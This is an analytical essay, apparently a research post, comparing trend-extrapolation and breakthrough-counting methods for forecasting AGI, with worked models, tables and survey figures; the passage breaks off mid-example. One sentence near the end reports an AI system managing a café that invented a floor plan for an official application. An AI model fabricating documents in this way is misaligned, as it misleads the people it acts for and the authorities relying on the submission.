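Forecasters who extrapolate trends can treat reasoning models as the latest in a series of methods that arrive in time to keep progress going. Extending METR's record from GPT-4's horizon of 3.5 minutes, with a doubling every 196 days, gives a horizon of about 7 hours in November 2026. The actual figure was about 40 hours, which that trend would have reached some 16 months later. The forecast would have been too low even though the 196-day rate already partly reflects reasoning models. In January 2026, Cotra allowed for the speed-up, which was already visible, and predicted 24 hours by the end of the year, which was also too low.

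In one version of the trend reading, the faster pace is temporary. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of compute. A company that uses 1% of its training compute for reinforcement learning can increase that amount tenfold while raising the total by 9%, but if the share is already half, the same increase multiplies the total by 5.5. METR's November 2026 doubling time does not yet show a return to the old pace.

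Forecasters who count breakthroughs argue that progress would have slowed without this discovery. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes puts reinforcement learning on checkable tasks among the changes that can't really be measured as gains in efficiency. On his view, no one could have predicted it from the steady growth in efficiency before 2024.

The record of ordinary models only partly supports this reading. They improved more slowly than reasoning models, but their progress did not slow down while companies were still releasing them. GPT-4.5, the last model that Epoch AI classed as ordinary, was about 2 points above the trend line for ordinary models in February 2025. Progress might have slowed later as good training text ran short, but there are few later models to check because the leading companies had switched to reasoning models.

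Some of the acceleration may not have come from reasoning. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 134.3 on the ECI, up from 130 for the June version, and neither was a reasoning model. According to Anthropic's figures, prediction error after pretraining barely changed between the two versions, so the gain probably came from later stages of training.

Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates that, without written reasoning, recent models such as GPT-5.5 could answer questions that take people about three minutes, and that this time horizon had doubled about once a year since 2019. AI would have progressed faster than that even without the discovery of reasoning models, because ordinary models could already write out some of their working. The study also used different tasks from METR's.

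### Evidence that could separate them

The best evidence would come from training a model with 2026 levels of compute and data, but without reinforcement learning on chains of reasoning. If it scored well below the old 6-point line, the breakthrough forecasters would be right that progress would have slowed without reasoning models. If it landed on the line, reasoning models added to a trend that was continuing anyway. Companies could provide a weaker version of this test by publishing the benchmark scores their models get before reasoning training, though they may now design those models with the later training in mind.

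Future growth would help show which forecasting method works better, particularly once compute spent on reinforcement learning can no longer grow faster than total compute. If progress then slows and recovers only when researchers find another major method, breakthroughs determine the pace, and a trend forecast depends on whether they keep arriving on time. If growth continues through many modest improvements, counting breakthroughs would predict little.

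Forecasters also need better records of progress on work that a computer can't easily check. The three measures on which Epoch AI found acceleration mostly cover programming and maths, where reinforcement learning works best. If progress in fields such as writing or management continued at its earlier rate, reasoning models sped up only part of the trend, and a forecast for AGI would have to use the slower rate for abilities in those fields.

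## What date does a count of missing breakthroughs give?

To turn a count of missing breakthroughs into a date, a forecaster also needs to estimate how often breakthroughs arrive. Suppose k are missing and they arrive independently, as in the earlier model of efficiency gains, with one every four years on average. The wait until the last missing one then follows a gamma distribution, which describes the sum of k random waits.

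If two discoveries are missing, the chance of getting both within five years takes three steps to calculate:

1. At one every four years, the expected number of discoveries in five years is 5/4 = 1.25.
2. The chance of no discoveries is e^(−1.25) = 0.287, and the chance of exactly one is 1.25 × 0.287 = 0.358.
3. The chance of two or more is therefore 1 − 0.287 − 0.358 = 0.355, or about 36%.

| Missing discoveries | Median wait | Chance within 5 years | Chance within 10 years |
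|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 years | 71% | 92% |
| 2 | 6.7 years | 36% | 71% |
| 3 | 10.7 years | 13% | 46% |
| 5 | 18.7 years | 1% | 11% |
| 10 | 38.7 years | practically zero | 0.03% |

The table assumes that AGI follows as soon as the last missing discovery is made. If no discoveries are missing, this method gives no date, and the forecaster has to ask how long it will take to scale up existing methods.

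### How uncertain are the two numbers?

Even if a forecaster knew k, luck would make the date uncertain. Not knowing k usually makes it more uncertain still. The variance of the wait has one part for each:

variance of wait = (4 years)² × (mean of k + variance of k)

The mean of k reflects uncertainty about when discoveries will arrive, and the variance of k reflects uncertainty about how many are missing. If a forecaster considers values of 1, 2, 3, 5 and 10 for k equally likely, the mean is 4.2 and the variance is 10.2, so uncertainty about k accounts for 71% of the total.

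In interviews in January 2026, Demis Hassabis put the number of missing breakthroughs at "one or two" and at "less than five". This small difference changes the forecast considerably. If "one or two" means that one and two are equally likely, the chance of AGI within five years is 53%. If "less than five" means that every number from one to four is equally likely, the chance is 31%.

The rate is hard to estimate too. Counting AlexNet (2012), the Transformer (2017) and reasoning models (2024) as three breakthroughs in twelve years gives one every four years, but this overstates the rate because the twelve years begin with a breakthrough. The average gap between them was six years, which raises the median wait for two more from 6.7 years to 10. With only three events, the 95% interval for the rate runs from one every 1.4 years to one every 19, so the rate may be as uncertain as k.

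The count of missing breakthroughs and the rate at which they arrive have to use the same definition of a breakthrough. A forecaster might count two missing discoveries on the scale of the Transformer, then take the rate from a looser list that averages one breakthrough a year. That mismatch alone would cut the median wait to 1.7 years.

Counting smaller discoveries doesn't have to change the average wait. Twenty small discoveries arriving every 0.4 years on average take an average of eight years, the same as two large ones arriving every four years. But the 80% range narrows from 2–16 years to 6–10 years. A forecaster who divides the same missing work into smaller pieces will therefore seem to know the date more precisely, unless they are also less certain how many pieces there are.

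The gamma model also counts any breakthrough towards the total, when AGI may need particular ones. If only half of new breakthroughs are among the missing ones, every wait doubles. But different teams can work on different problems at the same time. If five discoveries are missing and each takes an average of four years from now, independently of the others, the median wait for all five is 8.2 years instead of 18.7.

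### The Median Group's model

The Median Group published a forecasting model in 2018, and later revised it, that replaces a single guess at k with a probability distribution. Epoch AI reviewed it alongside other forecasts and describes how it works:

1. List the past discoveries judged to be at least as significant as the LSTM.
2. Fit a straight line to the number of discoveries since 1945, which gives a constant rate.
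3. Choose a probability distribution for the share of the necessary discoveries that people have already made. Users can enter their own or use a Pareto distribution, which has a fat tail and so gives considerable weight to AGI needing vastly more discoveries.
4. Extend the line and calculate the chance that it has reached the required total by each year.

Epoch AI's summary of the results gives a 4% chance of AGI or similarly transformative AI by 2030, 8% by 2050 and 15% by 2100. The chance reaches 10% in 2060 and 50% only after 3000. Epoch AI filled in some of the figures in its review by fitting a curve to the others, so the 50% date is less exact than the model's published probabilities.

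A simplified version of the model can show where the extreme median comes from. Suppose that all the discoveries on the list came at a steady rate from 1945 to 2018, so they represent 73 years of progress. Under a Pareto distribution, the chance that AGI needs more than m times as many discoveries as people have made is m^(−a), where a smaller value of a means a fatter tail. After another t years, people will have made 1 + t/73 times as many discoveries as in 2018, so:

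chance of AGI within t years = 1 − (1 + t/73)^(−a)

Setting a to 0.23 gives a 3% chance by 2030, 8% by 2050, 10% by 2060 and 16% by 2100, which closely matches Epoch AI's summary. The value comes from fitting the formula to that summary, and the Median Group's own software may work differently. The median is about the year 3430. Changing one assumption at a time has these effects:

| Change to the simplified model | Median year |
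|---|---|
| None | 3430 |
| Split every discovery on the list into two | 3430 |
| Raise the future rate by a quarter | 3150 |
| Add as many discoveries from before 1945 as the list has since | 4840 |
| Let the rate grow by 3% a year | 2140 |
| Set a to 1 | 2091 |
| Set a to 1 and let the rate grow by 3% a year | 2057 |

Splitting each discovery into two doesn't change the forecast date, because it doubles both the number of discoveries already made and the rate at which they are made. This is an advantage over a fixed guess at k, the number of breakthroughs still missing, which depends heavily on how the forecaster divides up the missing work.

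Including very old discoveries matters more. According to *More Insight Timelines*, a short post proposing similar lists for other fields, the Median Group's 2018 list goes back to China's Han dynasty. Counting discoveries from before 1945 raises the number already made but not the modern rate of discovery. If there are as many of them as later ones, every estimated wait doubles.

A list of breakthroughs will tend to miss some of the latest ones, because people may need years to recognise that a discovery was as significant as the LSTM. This makes the recent rate look too low, but even if the true rate were a quarter higher, the median date would still be after 3100.

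Epoch AI argues that the rate of discovery may not be constant. Researchers may have made the easiest discoveries first, which would slow them down, or growing investment may speed them up. With growth of 3% a year, the median date is almost 1,300 years earlier.

Still, the fat tail is the main cause of the extreme median. With a at 0.23, there is an even chance that AGI needs more than twenty times as many discoveries as people had made by 2018, and a 35% chance that it needs more than a hundred times as many. At a constant rate of discovery, meeting the median requirement would take fourteen centuries. If a is 1, people are equally likely to have made any share of the necessary discoveries by 2018, from 0% to 100%, and the median is 2091 even with no growth in the rate.

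The tail's effect is also clearer in the nearer term. Growth of 3% a year raises the chance of AGI by 2050 from 8% to only 12%, while setting a to 1 raises it to 30%. We can't tell from the dated list of discoveries which value of a is right, because the list contains no information about how many discoveries remain.

Eight members of Epoch AI's staff rated how far they trusted five explicit models, including this one. They gave it an average weight of 3%, and two gave it none. Their doubts seem reasonable if they concern the median, but the model can still help check how much a forecast depends on a belief about what is missing.

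### Counting failed attempts instead

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, estimated when AGI might arrive without listing the discoveries it would require. He asked what someone should believe if they knew only how much effort had gone into AI since 1956 and that nobody had yet built AGI. He defined AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

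He started with Laplace's rule of succession, an eighteenth-century formula for the chance of something that has never happened. After N failed attempts, the chance that the next one succeeds is 1/(N + 2). If each year from 1957 to 2020 is a failed attempt, the chance of success in 2021 is 1/66, and the chance of success by 2036 is about 20%.

The rule has absurd implications for the early years. As Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) points out, the founders of the field in 1956 should have expected a 50% chance of AGI in the first year and a 91% chance within ten. Davidson therefore replaced the initial 50% with a much lower "first-trial probability", which he based on how long other ambitious technologies had taken. His central value was 1/300, which gives:

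chance of AGI next year = 1 / (300 + number of failed years)

After 64 failures, the probability of success on the next trial is 1/364, and the chance of success over the next 16 years is about 4%. A first-trial probability of 1/1,000 lowers the 16-year chance to around 1%, and one of 1/100 raises it to 9%.

Davidson also counted attempts by the growth in researchers' work or in the compute used for the largest AI systems. Both were growing fast, so the same 16 years contained many more attempts, and the central estimates rose to 8% and 15%. Combining the versions, and allowing for the possibility that AGI never arrives, he put the chance of AGI at 8% by 2036, with a plausible range of 1–18%, and 20% by 2100. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, describes the framework's central estimates as running from the 2030s to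 mid-century. That is much earlier than Davidson's combined forecast, in which AGI is still unlikely by 2100.

His 20% by 2100 is close to the Median Group's 15%, but this isn't strong confirmation. The version that counts years can be rewritten as:

chance of AGI within t years = 1 − (1 + t/363)^(−1)

This is the simplified Median Group formula with *a* = 1 and 363 years in place of 73. Both models give late dates because they start with a large probability that AGI is far away, and a record of failures or past discoveries can only partly change that.

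Davidson's method also ignores partial progress. Every year without AGI lowers its forecast, including the years when GPT-4 and reasoning models were released. If AGI has not arrived by the end of 2026, the version that counts years gives a 2.6% chance of AGI in the following ten years. Davidson intended his result as a starting point to adjust with other evidence, and what AI can already do would now justify a large adjustment.

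If AGI requires a sequence of discoveries, its chance begins near zero and rises as developers make them. Davidson tested versions of his model in which developers must reach several goals, either independently or in order. These versions made early success less likely but hardly changed the chance of AGI by 2036, because he made no assumption about how many goals developers had reached by 2020. A count of breakthroughs adds information only if the forecaster knows which ones developers have already made.

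*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) lists conditions that must be met and multiplies their probabilities instead of estimating waiting times. The conditions include new algorithms for brain-like functions, AGI that costs less than about $25 an hour to run, and no decision to slow down. The result is very sensitive to small errors in the same direction. Ten conditions with a 60% chance each multiply to 0.6%, while ten with an 80% chance each multiply to 11%. Each probability must also assume that the earlier conditions have been met, which is difficult to do consistently. For example, a world that had discovered brain-like algorithms would probably have more money and talent to make them cheap.

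### Lists of missing abilities

Most people who count missing breakthroughs start with abilities that AI lacks. Steve Newman's *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* lists learning on the job, planning over long periods, using notes and other outside knowledge, and handling messy real-world tasks. In his slow scenario, overcoming AI's limits in reasoning and independent work takes breakthroughs on the scale of the Transformer and reasoning models, and one arrives only every few years. He thinks AGI within three or four years would need at least one such breakthrough a year.

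That suggests a k of about four, although Newman doesn't give a number. Counting from the start of 2025, four breakthroughs at one a year give a median date in late 2028. Newman had trouble imagining AGI before the end of that year. If the same four come at one every four years, the median is late 2039, eleven years later.

It is hard to name a new technique from 2025 or 2026 as important as reasoning models, though people may recognise one later. If there was none, a rate of one breakthrough every four years fits better than one a year. The chance of two years without a breakthrough is 61% at the slower rate and 14% at the faster one.

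Yet AI did not progress slowly in those two years. In Newman's slow scenario, problems that take people more than a few hours were especially hard for AI, but the record time horizon in METR's tests rose from about an hour in February 2025 to about a work week in November 2026. Reasoning models already existed when Newman wrote, so much of this gain probably came from extending a known method. Tillman (2026), in Forethought's newsletter, also thinks that long chains of reasoning have probably sped up general AI progress.

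The table compares several listed abilities with the record up to late 2026. Stuart Russell's entries come from his 2019 book, and the others from lists made in 2025 and 2026.

| Ability on the list | Status in late 2026 | What it took |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding language (Russell) | Largely achieved | The Transformer, which already existed, plus much more training |
| Planning long tasks (Russell, Newman) | Partly achieved, mainly for well-defined software work | Reasoning models, new since Russell's list but not since Newman's |
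| Keeping notes and to-do lists (Newman) | Largely achieved | Mostly ordinary software around the model |
| Making original discoveries (Hassabis) | Partly achieved, in mathematics | Unclear |
| Continual learning (Newman, Hassabis) | Apparently still missing | – |
| Learning from few examples (Kokotajlo) | Apparently still missing | – |

Language and note-taking needed no major discovery after the lists appeared, while planning improved greatly after a discovery that Russell had not specified. The two abilities that still seem to be missing might need new discoveries, but further work on existing methods might also produce them. LeCun's failed prediction about the object on the table is a reason not to be too sure that new discoveries are needed.

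It is also debatable whether AI has met several of the entries. Newman was most doubtful about plans with no clear right or wrong outcome, while METR's tasks usually have a clear test of success. AI has made progress in mathematics, but Hassabis's test for original discovery was inventing a new theory of physics, which is different from proving a conjecture that someone has already stated.

The number of abilities on such a list may not equal k, the number of discoveries needed. One discovery might let AI learn both continually and from few examples, or each of these abilities might need several discoveries. If discoveries come once every four years on average, the median wait is 23 years if the six abilities need six separate discoveries, but less than seven years if two discoveries would provide them all.

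People who say that AGI needs a "new paradigm" may also disagree about how much has to be new. *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, predicts that AGI will still use neural networks and probably deep learning, which means training networks with many layers. Yann LeCun thinks the first AGI may use deep learning without being a language model, while the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus favours combining deep learning with other approaches. On either view, much of the work is already done, so it is hard to justify a large probability that people have made less than 1% of the necessary discoveries.

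There may also be no identifiable set of missing discoveries. *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* asks whether the path to AGI will include "aha" moments or be such a long grind that nobody can identify the key insights afterwards. If it is a grind, a forecaster could still choose a value of k but couldn't observe when it had fallen by one.

### What researchers say about scaling

Surveys can show whether researchers think anything is missing, though not how much. In 2025 a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. Of the respondents, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

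The answer implies that most respondents thought k was probably at least one, which only loosely constrains the date. Someone who believed that exactly one breakthrough was missing, and that breakthroughs come every four years on average, could agree with the majority and still put the chance of AGI within five years at 71%. The phrase "current approaches" was also ambiguous at the time, because reasoning models were only a few months old and respondents may have disagreed about whether to include them. Hassabis's 50-50 estimate from April 2026 is more recent, but it is one person's view.

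Other surveys have asked for dates, which we can convert into a rough count. Epoch AI's summary of AI Impacts' 2022 survey gives a median of 2059, based on 738 researchers, or 17% of those invited. At one breakthrough every four years, that 37-year wait corresponds to between nine and ten missing breakthroughs. The next survey, of 2,778 researchers in 2023, had a median of 2047, which corresponds to about six. Three breakthroughs would take twelve years at that rate, but the surveys were only a year apart. The respondents must have changed their minds about how much was missing or how fast it would come, probably because ChatGPT and GPT-4 had appeared in between.

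## What date does a trend give, and why does it differ?

A forecaster who extrapolates a trend needs two numbers to get a date. One is G, the factor by which effective compute must rise before AI reaches AGI. The other is g, the factor by which it grows each year. The wait is then:

wait in years = ln G / ln g

Suppose again that AGI needs a thousand times more effective compute than today's models have, that training compute grows fourfold a year, and that efficiency grows threefold a year. Effective compute then grows 4 × 3 = 12-fold a year, so a thousandfold increase takes ln 1000 / ln 12 = 6.91 / 2.48, or about 2.8 years. If we count from December 2026, AGI would arrive in autumn 2029.

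| Increase needed for AGI | Wait if both grow (12-fold a year) | Wait if only training compute grows (4-fold) | Wait if only efficiency grows (3-fold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000-fold | 2.8 years | 5.0 years | 6.3 years |
| 1 million-fold | 5.6 years | 10.0 years | 12.6 years |
| 1 billion-fold | 8.3 years | 14.9 years | 18.9 years |

If a forecaster extrapolating a trend guesses that a thousandfold increase is required when the true figure is a million-fold, the forecast date will be only 2.8 years too early at the current growth rate. If breakthroughs arrive every four years, a forecaster who counts them and overlooks three will be 12 years too early on average.

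The two methods can give dates about nine years apart even when they consider the same three discoveries. Suppose each discovery would bring a tenfold compute-equivalent gain, about the same as the estimate for reasoning models. Together they would bring a thousandfold gain. A trend forecaster expects AI to gain that much in 2.8 years, on the assumption that larger training runs and many small improvements can make up for a discovery that hasn't arrived. A forecaster who counts breakthroughs thinks nothing can replace the three discoveries and expects them to take 12 years. Most of the difference between the dates comes from this disagreement about whether other progress can replace the discoveries.

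### If compute stops growing

Suppose companies stopped increasing training compute today. If methods improve with time alone, efficiency would still triple every year, and the thousandfold gain would take 6.3 years.

If the gains depend on scale, they stop growing when training runs stop growing, and the thousandfold gain may never come. If half of the growth in efficiency (on a log scale) continued, the wait would be 12.6 years. If only 12% continued, the share that Gundlach's team attributed to changes other than the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, the wait would be about 52 years.

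Growth is unlikely to stop suddenly. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, although this spending covers much more than training. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* forecasts that compute, investment, data and energy use will keep growing exponentially until 2030. It lists investor sentiment, tight regulation and shortages of chips or energy as the most credible causes of an earlier slowdown.

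A slowdown around 2030 affects the forecast only if AGI needs a very large increase in effective compute. At twelvefold growth a year, effective compute rises about 20,000-fold in four years, so a forecaster who thinks AGI needs a thousandfold increase expects it before the slowdown begins. For a forecaster who thinks it needs a millionfold increase, the wait would rise from 5.6 to 7.5 years if training compute stopped growing at the end of 2030 and efficiency kept tripling each year.

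### Cotra's biological anchors

The factor of a thousand is only an illustration, and a real forecast needs a basis for its requirement. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, based hers on biology. She was forecasting "transformative AI", which she defined in AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021) as software that makes the economy grow ten times faster, so that it doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25.

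Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* and Epoch AI's review of forecasts describe her method, which has four main steps:

1. Estimate how much computation the human brain does.
2. Estimate how much compute it would take to train a neural network of similar power with the methods of 2020.
3. Reduce that amount each year to allow for better algorithms.
4. Forecast the price of compute and the amount companies will spend, and find the year when they can afford the training run.

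Cotra had no single way to do the second step, so she used several "anchors" and gave each a weight. One was the computation a brain does in a human lifetime, which could be as low as 10^24 FLOP. Another was the computation done by all animal brains in evolutionary history, which could be as high as 10^52. Others started from the size of the brain or the genome. A fairly small error in the requirement changes the forecast date only slightly, but this range is so wide that effective compute would take 26 years to rise from the bottom to the top, even if it grew twelvefold every year.

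The resulting median was about 2050 (2052 in Epoch AI's table). In 2022 Cotra moved her own median to 2040, partly because she had lowered her threshold for what counts as transformative and had become more confident that scaling up deep learning could reach it.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026) finds that Ajeya Cotra's largest error was in the growth rate of effective compute. She expected it to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Her forecast for spending and chip prices was close, but she expected efficiency to grow about 1.3-fold a year, and it grew about threefold.

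Cotra started from the 1.7-fold annual gain that Hernandez and Brown found in image recognition. She then assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers couldn't optimise directly for a task that nobody had yet achieved. She wrote then that she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other.

A simplified calculation shows how much the error mattered. Astral Codex Ten describes the gap between the models of 2020 and AGI as about twelve orders of magnitude, or a trillionfold:

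| Assumed growth in effective compute | Time to grow a trillionfold | Date, counting from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6-fold a year (expected) | 21.6 years | 2042 |
| 8.3-fold a year (only the efficiency rate corrected) | 13.1 years | 2033 |
| 10.7-fold a year (actual) | 11.7 years | 2032 |

(Cotra's own median was later than 2042 because she used a wide range of requirements and expected growth in spending to slow.)

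Correcting the efficiency rate alone moves the date by almost nine years, whereas a thousandfold error in the requirement would have moved it by less than three at the actual growth rate. The growth rate is therefore the first thing to check in a trend forecast, and published estimates of efficiency growth still range from almost nothing to many times Cotra's figure. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had criticised the model as overconfident because it used single values for such rates instead of ranges. The model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those that many forecasters now expect.

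Tom Davidson later extended Cotra's approach to include AI that speeds up AI research. *Takeoff speeds update* used newer figures in his model, raising growth in effective compute from about 2.5-fold to 12-fold a year. It also cut the requirement from 10^36 to about 10^32 FLOP, because AI could already automate a small share of research tasks. The updated model predicts full automation of the economy around 2030, or 2035 with conservative settings. If the gap in effective compute were a trillionfold, the faster growth would close it about 19 years sooner, and the ten-thousandfold lower requirement would save less than four more years.

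### The AI Futures Model

By 2025, forecasters could set the requirement by looking at what AI systems do instead of what brains do. The AI Futures Model, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues released in December 2025, does this. It first forecasts when an Automated Coder will arrive, which is a much narrower target than AGI. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code.

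In its original version, described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, the forecast works roughly as follows:

1. Work out how METR's time horizon rises with effective compute, using the length of task that models complete 80% of the time instead of 50%.
2. Guess how long the horizon of an Automated Coder would be, and read off the effective compute it needs.
3. Forecast effective compute from the leading company's computing power, its research staff and the help they get from AI.
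4. Run the calculation many times with different values for the uncertain numbers, which gives a range of dates.

The forecasters can therefore expect slower growth if chips or money run short, which a straight line through METR's data can't show.

The date depends heavily on their choice of curve for the time horizon. They prefer one in which each doubling takes less effective compute than the last. They reason that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, so the curve has to reach infinity at some point. When Kokotajlo used steady exponential growth instead, his date for an Automated Coder moved from 2029 to 2034. When he also assumed the faster doubling time seen in recent models, about four months, the date was 2030. A curve that reached infinity also fitted the record of warship sizes well until it failed, which is a reason for caution.

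Both forecasters then adjusted the results by judgement. Kokotajlo added a year, giving a median of 2030, and Lifland moved his from late 2030 to mid-2032 to allow for mistakes in the model and shortages of data. Lifland's 80% range ran from mid-2027 to 2085, and Kokotajlo gave a 6% chance that AGI would still not exist in 2050.

Three months later, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The starting points differ slightly from the December figures. METR had published a revised set of tasks, and new models had kept up the fast pace. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also cut the required horizon from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

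In the following hypothetical example, changing the doubling time moves the date more than changing the required horizon. Suppose the 80% horizon is now one hour and an Automated Coder needs a horizon of one work year, or about 2,000 hours. That takes 11 doublings, or 3.7 years at four months each. Raising the requirement to three work years adds only about six months, while lengthening the doubling time to 5.5 months adds 1.4 years. The doubling time has a similar kind of effect in the full model. According to a comment on the AI Futures Project's blog, changing Kokotajlo's doubling time from 4 to 4.5 months moves his date from June to October 2028.

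### Coding uplift and revenue

The time horizon has a serious weakness as a measure, because nobody knows how long it would have to be for a company to do without human programmers. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added two other measures, coding uplift and revenue.

Coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up the work of software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the forecasters extrapolate the uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo's central estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. The simplest version of the calculation is:

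1. The quantity has to grow from 2 − 1 = 1 to 20 − 1 = 19.
2. That takes log₂ 19 = 4.25 doublings.
3. At five months each, the wait is about 21 months, which gives May 2028.

Raising the required uplift from 20 to 32, the full model's central value, delays the date by less than four months. The estimate of current uplift matters more. Kokotajlo treats 1.04, from a METR study, as roughly the lowest plausible value, and starting from that value gives a date of spring 2030. Surveys of Anthropic's staff gave an average uplift of 4 in April 2026, but people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

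The forecasters also extrapolate a leading AI company's revenue as its models improve. Revenue has so far grown tenfold for every 15-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index. They give this method less weight than the uplift method because a company can earn more without better models, by winning customers or using more of its chips to serve them.

All three yardsticks gave similar dates for an Automated Coder, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. The agreement is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than three independent forecasts would be, because the same people chose the numbers for each yardstick and all three rely on the same forecast of effective compute. If the growth in that forecast is too fast, all three dates are too early.

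The August medians were slightly earlier than those from the spring. According to a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's post, Kokotajlo's median was November 2028 for an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, the project's closest equivalent to AGI. The same comment says his uplift method alone gave a median of October 2027 for an Automated Coder, with an 80% range from November 2026 to May 2031. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, thought the model's forecast was too confident and lowered the chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%.

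These dates are based on the assumption that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. They leave out any delay that governments or companies might impose, so they are not forecasts of when the systems will appear.

The medians have moved in both directions. The December 2025 model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's April 2025 model, and the forecasters attribute more of this change to better modelling than to new evidence. Evidence from early 2026 then moved the medians about a year and a half earlier. Other forecasters also shortened their timelines that year. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* raises its author's estimated chance that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%.

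### Count and trend forecasts side by side

Epoch AI's review lists several forecasting models in one table, with figures from late 2022 and early 2023. Among them, Biological anchors is the clearest example of extrapolating trends, and the Median Group's model is the clearest example of counting breakthroughs.

| Model | What it uses | Chance by 2030 | Chance by 2050 | Chance by 2100 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
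| Biological anchors | Growth in effective compute | 8% | 47% | 78% | 2052 |
| Whole brain emulation | Progress in hardware, brain scanning and neuroscience | 1% | 25% | 88% | 2064 |
| Davidson's priors | Past effort that has not produced AGI | 6% | 11% | 20% | After 2100 |
| Phase transitions | How often the economy has changed to a faster mode of growth | 3% | 8% | 21% | After 2100 |
| Median Group | Number of discoveries | 4% | 8% | 15% | After 3000 |

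The trend model and the count give chances of transformative AI by 2030 that differ only by a factor of two, and both look low today. The gap is much larger for later dates, with biological anchors giving a 78% chance by 2100 and the Median Group's model giving 15%.

Epoch AI attributes this to the long tails of the models based on broad historical patterns. These models give a substantial chance that AGI is centuries away, and Epoch AI thinks a wait that long would most likely mean that AGI requires "several as-yet-unforeseen breakthroughs". The trend models extrapolate inputs that researchers already understand, so they give little probability to such futures.

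Averaging the models doesn't resolve the disagreement. Epoch AI's staff gave half of their total weight to biological anchors, and the weighted average gives a median AGI date of 2089. None of the five models has a median near that year, because some have medians around the middle of the century and the others have medians of 2100 or later. Judgement-based forecasts had medians from 2039 to 2060, much closer to those of the trend models.

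The models also predict different things. Cotra's target was much faster economic growth, Davidson's was software that can do virtually any cognitive task, and the AI Futures Model's main date is for automated coding. Wording alone can shift the date by decades. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the automation of all human occupations.

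Forecasters can disagree even when they share a definition. In *AI Timelines*, three forecasters estimated when AI could automate 99% of the jobs that people then did fully remotely. Their median estimates were 4 years away for Kokotajlo, 13 for Cotra, and 40 for Ege Erdil, who was then at Epoch AI.

### Does the curve lead to AGI?

A trend in inputs shows how much effective compute companies will have, but not whether any amount of it would produce AGI. Eliezer Yudkowsky raised this objection to Cotra's model. He expected a change of method that nobody could describe as a gain in efficiency, just as no one could build an aeroplane in 1900 but people could by 1920. On this view, it is a mistake to ask how much compute AGI needs, because scaling up current methods wouldn't produce it.

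Cotra's report distinguished steady improvements from "breakthrough" progress that could make an impossible training problem feasible, but her dates came mainly from the steady improvements.

In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026), Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, lists abilities that current training may not produce, including original insight and learning from few examples. He also points out that models do much worse at messy work than at tasks with a clear test of success. In one experiment, an AI system managed a real café in Stockholm. It arranged electricity and broadband and supervised two baristas, but it also invented a floor plan for an official application, and the café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. New cafés often lose money under human managers too, so this is weak evidence of a permanent limit.

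Wiblin reports METR's rule of thumb for tasks that a model has, on average, a 50% chance of completing: the model always succeeds at about a third of them, sometimes at another third, and never at the rest. A rising average can therefore hide tasks that the model can't do at all. Those tasks might become possible as the horizon grows, as earlier ones did, or some might need a new method.

Trend forecasters reply that people have predicted many times that AI progress would stall, and AI has kept improving. Astral Codex Ten found that no change of the kind Yudkowsky described had happened by early 2026, and that reasoning models were too small a departure to count as one. Wiblin notes that AI agents became useful for long programming projects in late 2025 without any visible progress on continual learning, which many experts had thought essential. When trend forecasters were wrong in 2026,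 they had often underestimated progress. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), Cotra writes that her January forecast for METR's time horizon looked clearly too conservative by early March.

This record is good evidence that the curve will continue for a few more years, but weaker evidence that continuing along it will lead to AGI, because every success so far has been at something less than AGI. A forecaster who expected a missing discovery to hold back progress only at the last stage would have predicted the same record.

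Yudkowsky's argument could also imply an earlier date for AGI. He thought that if the existing approach would take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find a better one first. A count of missing breakthroughs leaves out discoveries that AGI doesn't require but that would bring it sooner.

### Combining the two methods

A forecaster who takes the objection seriously can give some weight to each method. Kokotajlo mentions doing something similar with METR's trend, by giving new paradigms a percentage chance per year of changing its slope. In a simpler version, the trend either continues to AGI or stalls until researchers make a discovery, then resumes at its old rate.

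Suppose the forecaster believes the following:

- AGI needs a thousandfold increase in effective compute, which takes 2.8 years without a stall.
- There is a 40% chance that the trend stalls somewhere on the way.
- If it stalls, one discovery is missing, and such discoveries arrive every four years on average.

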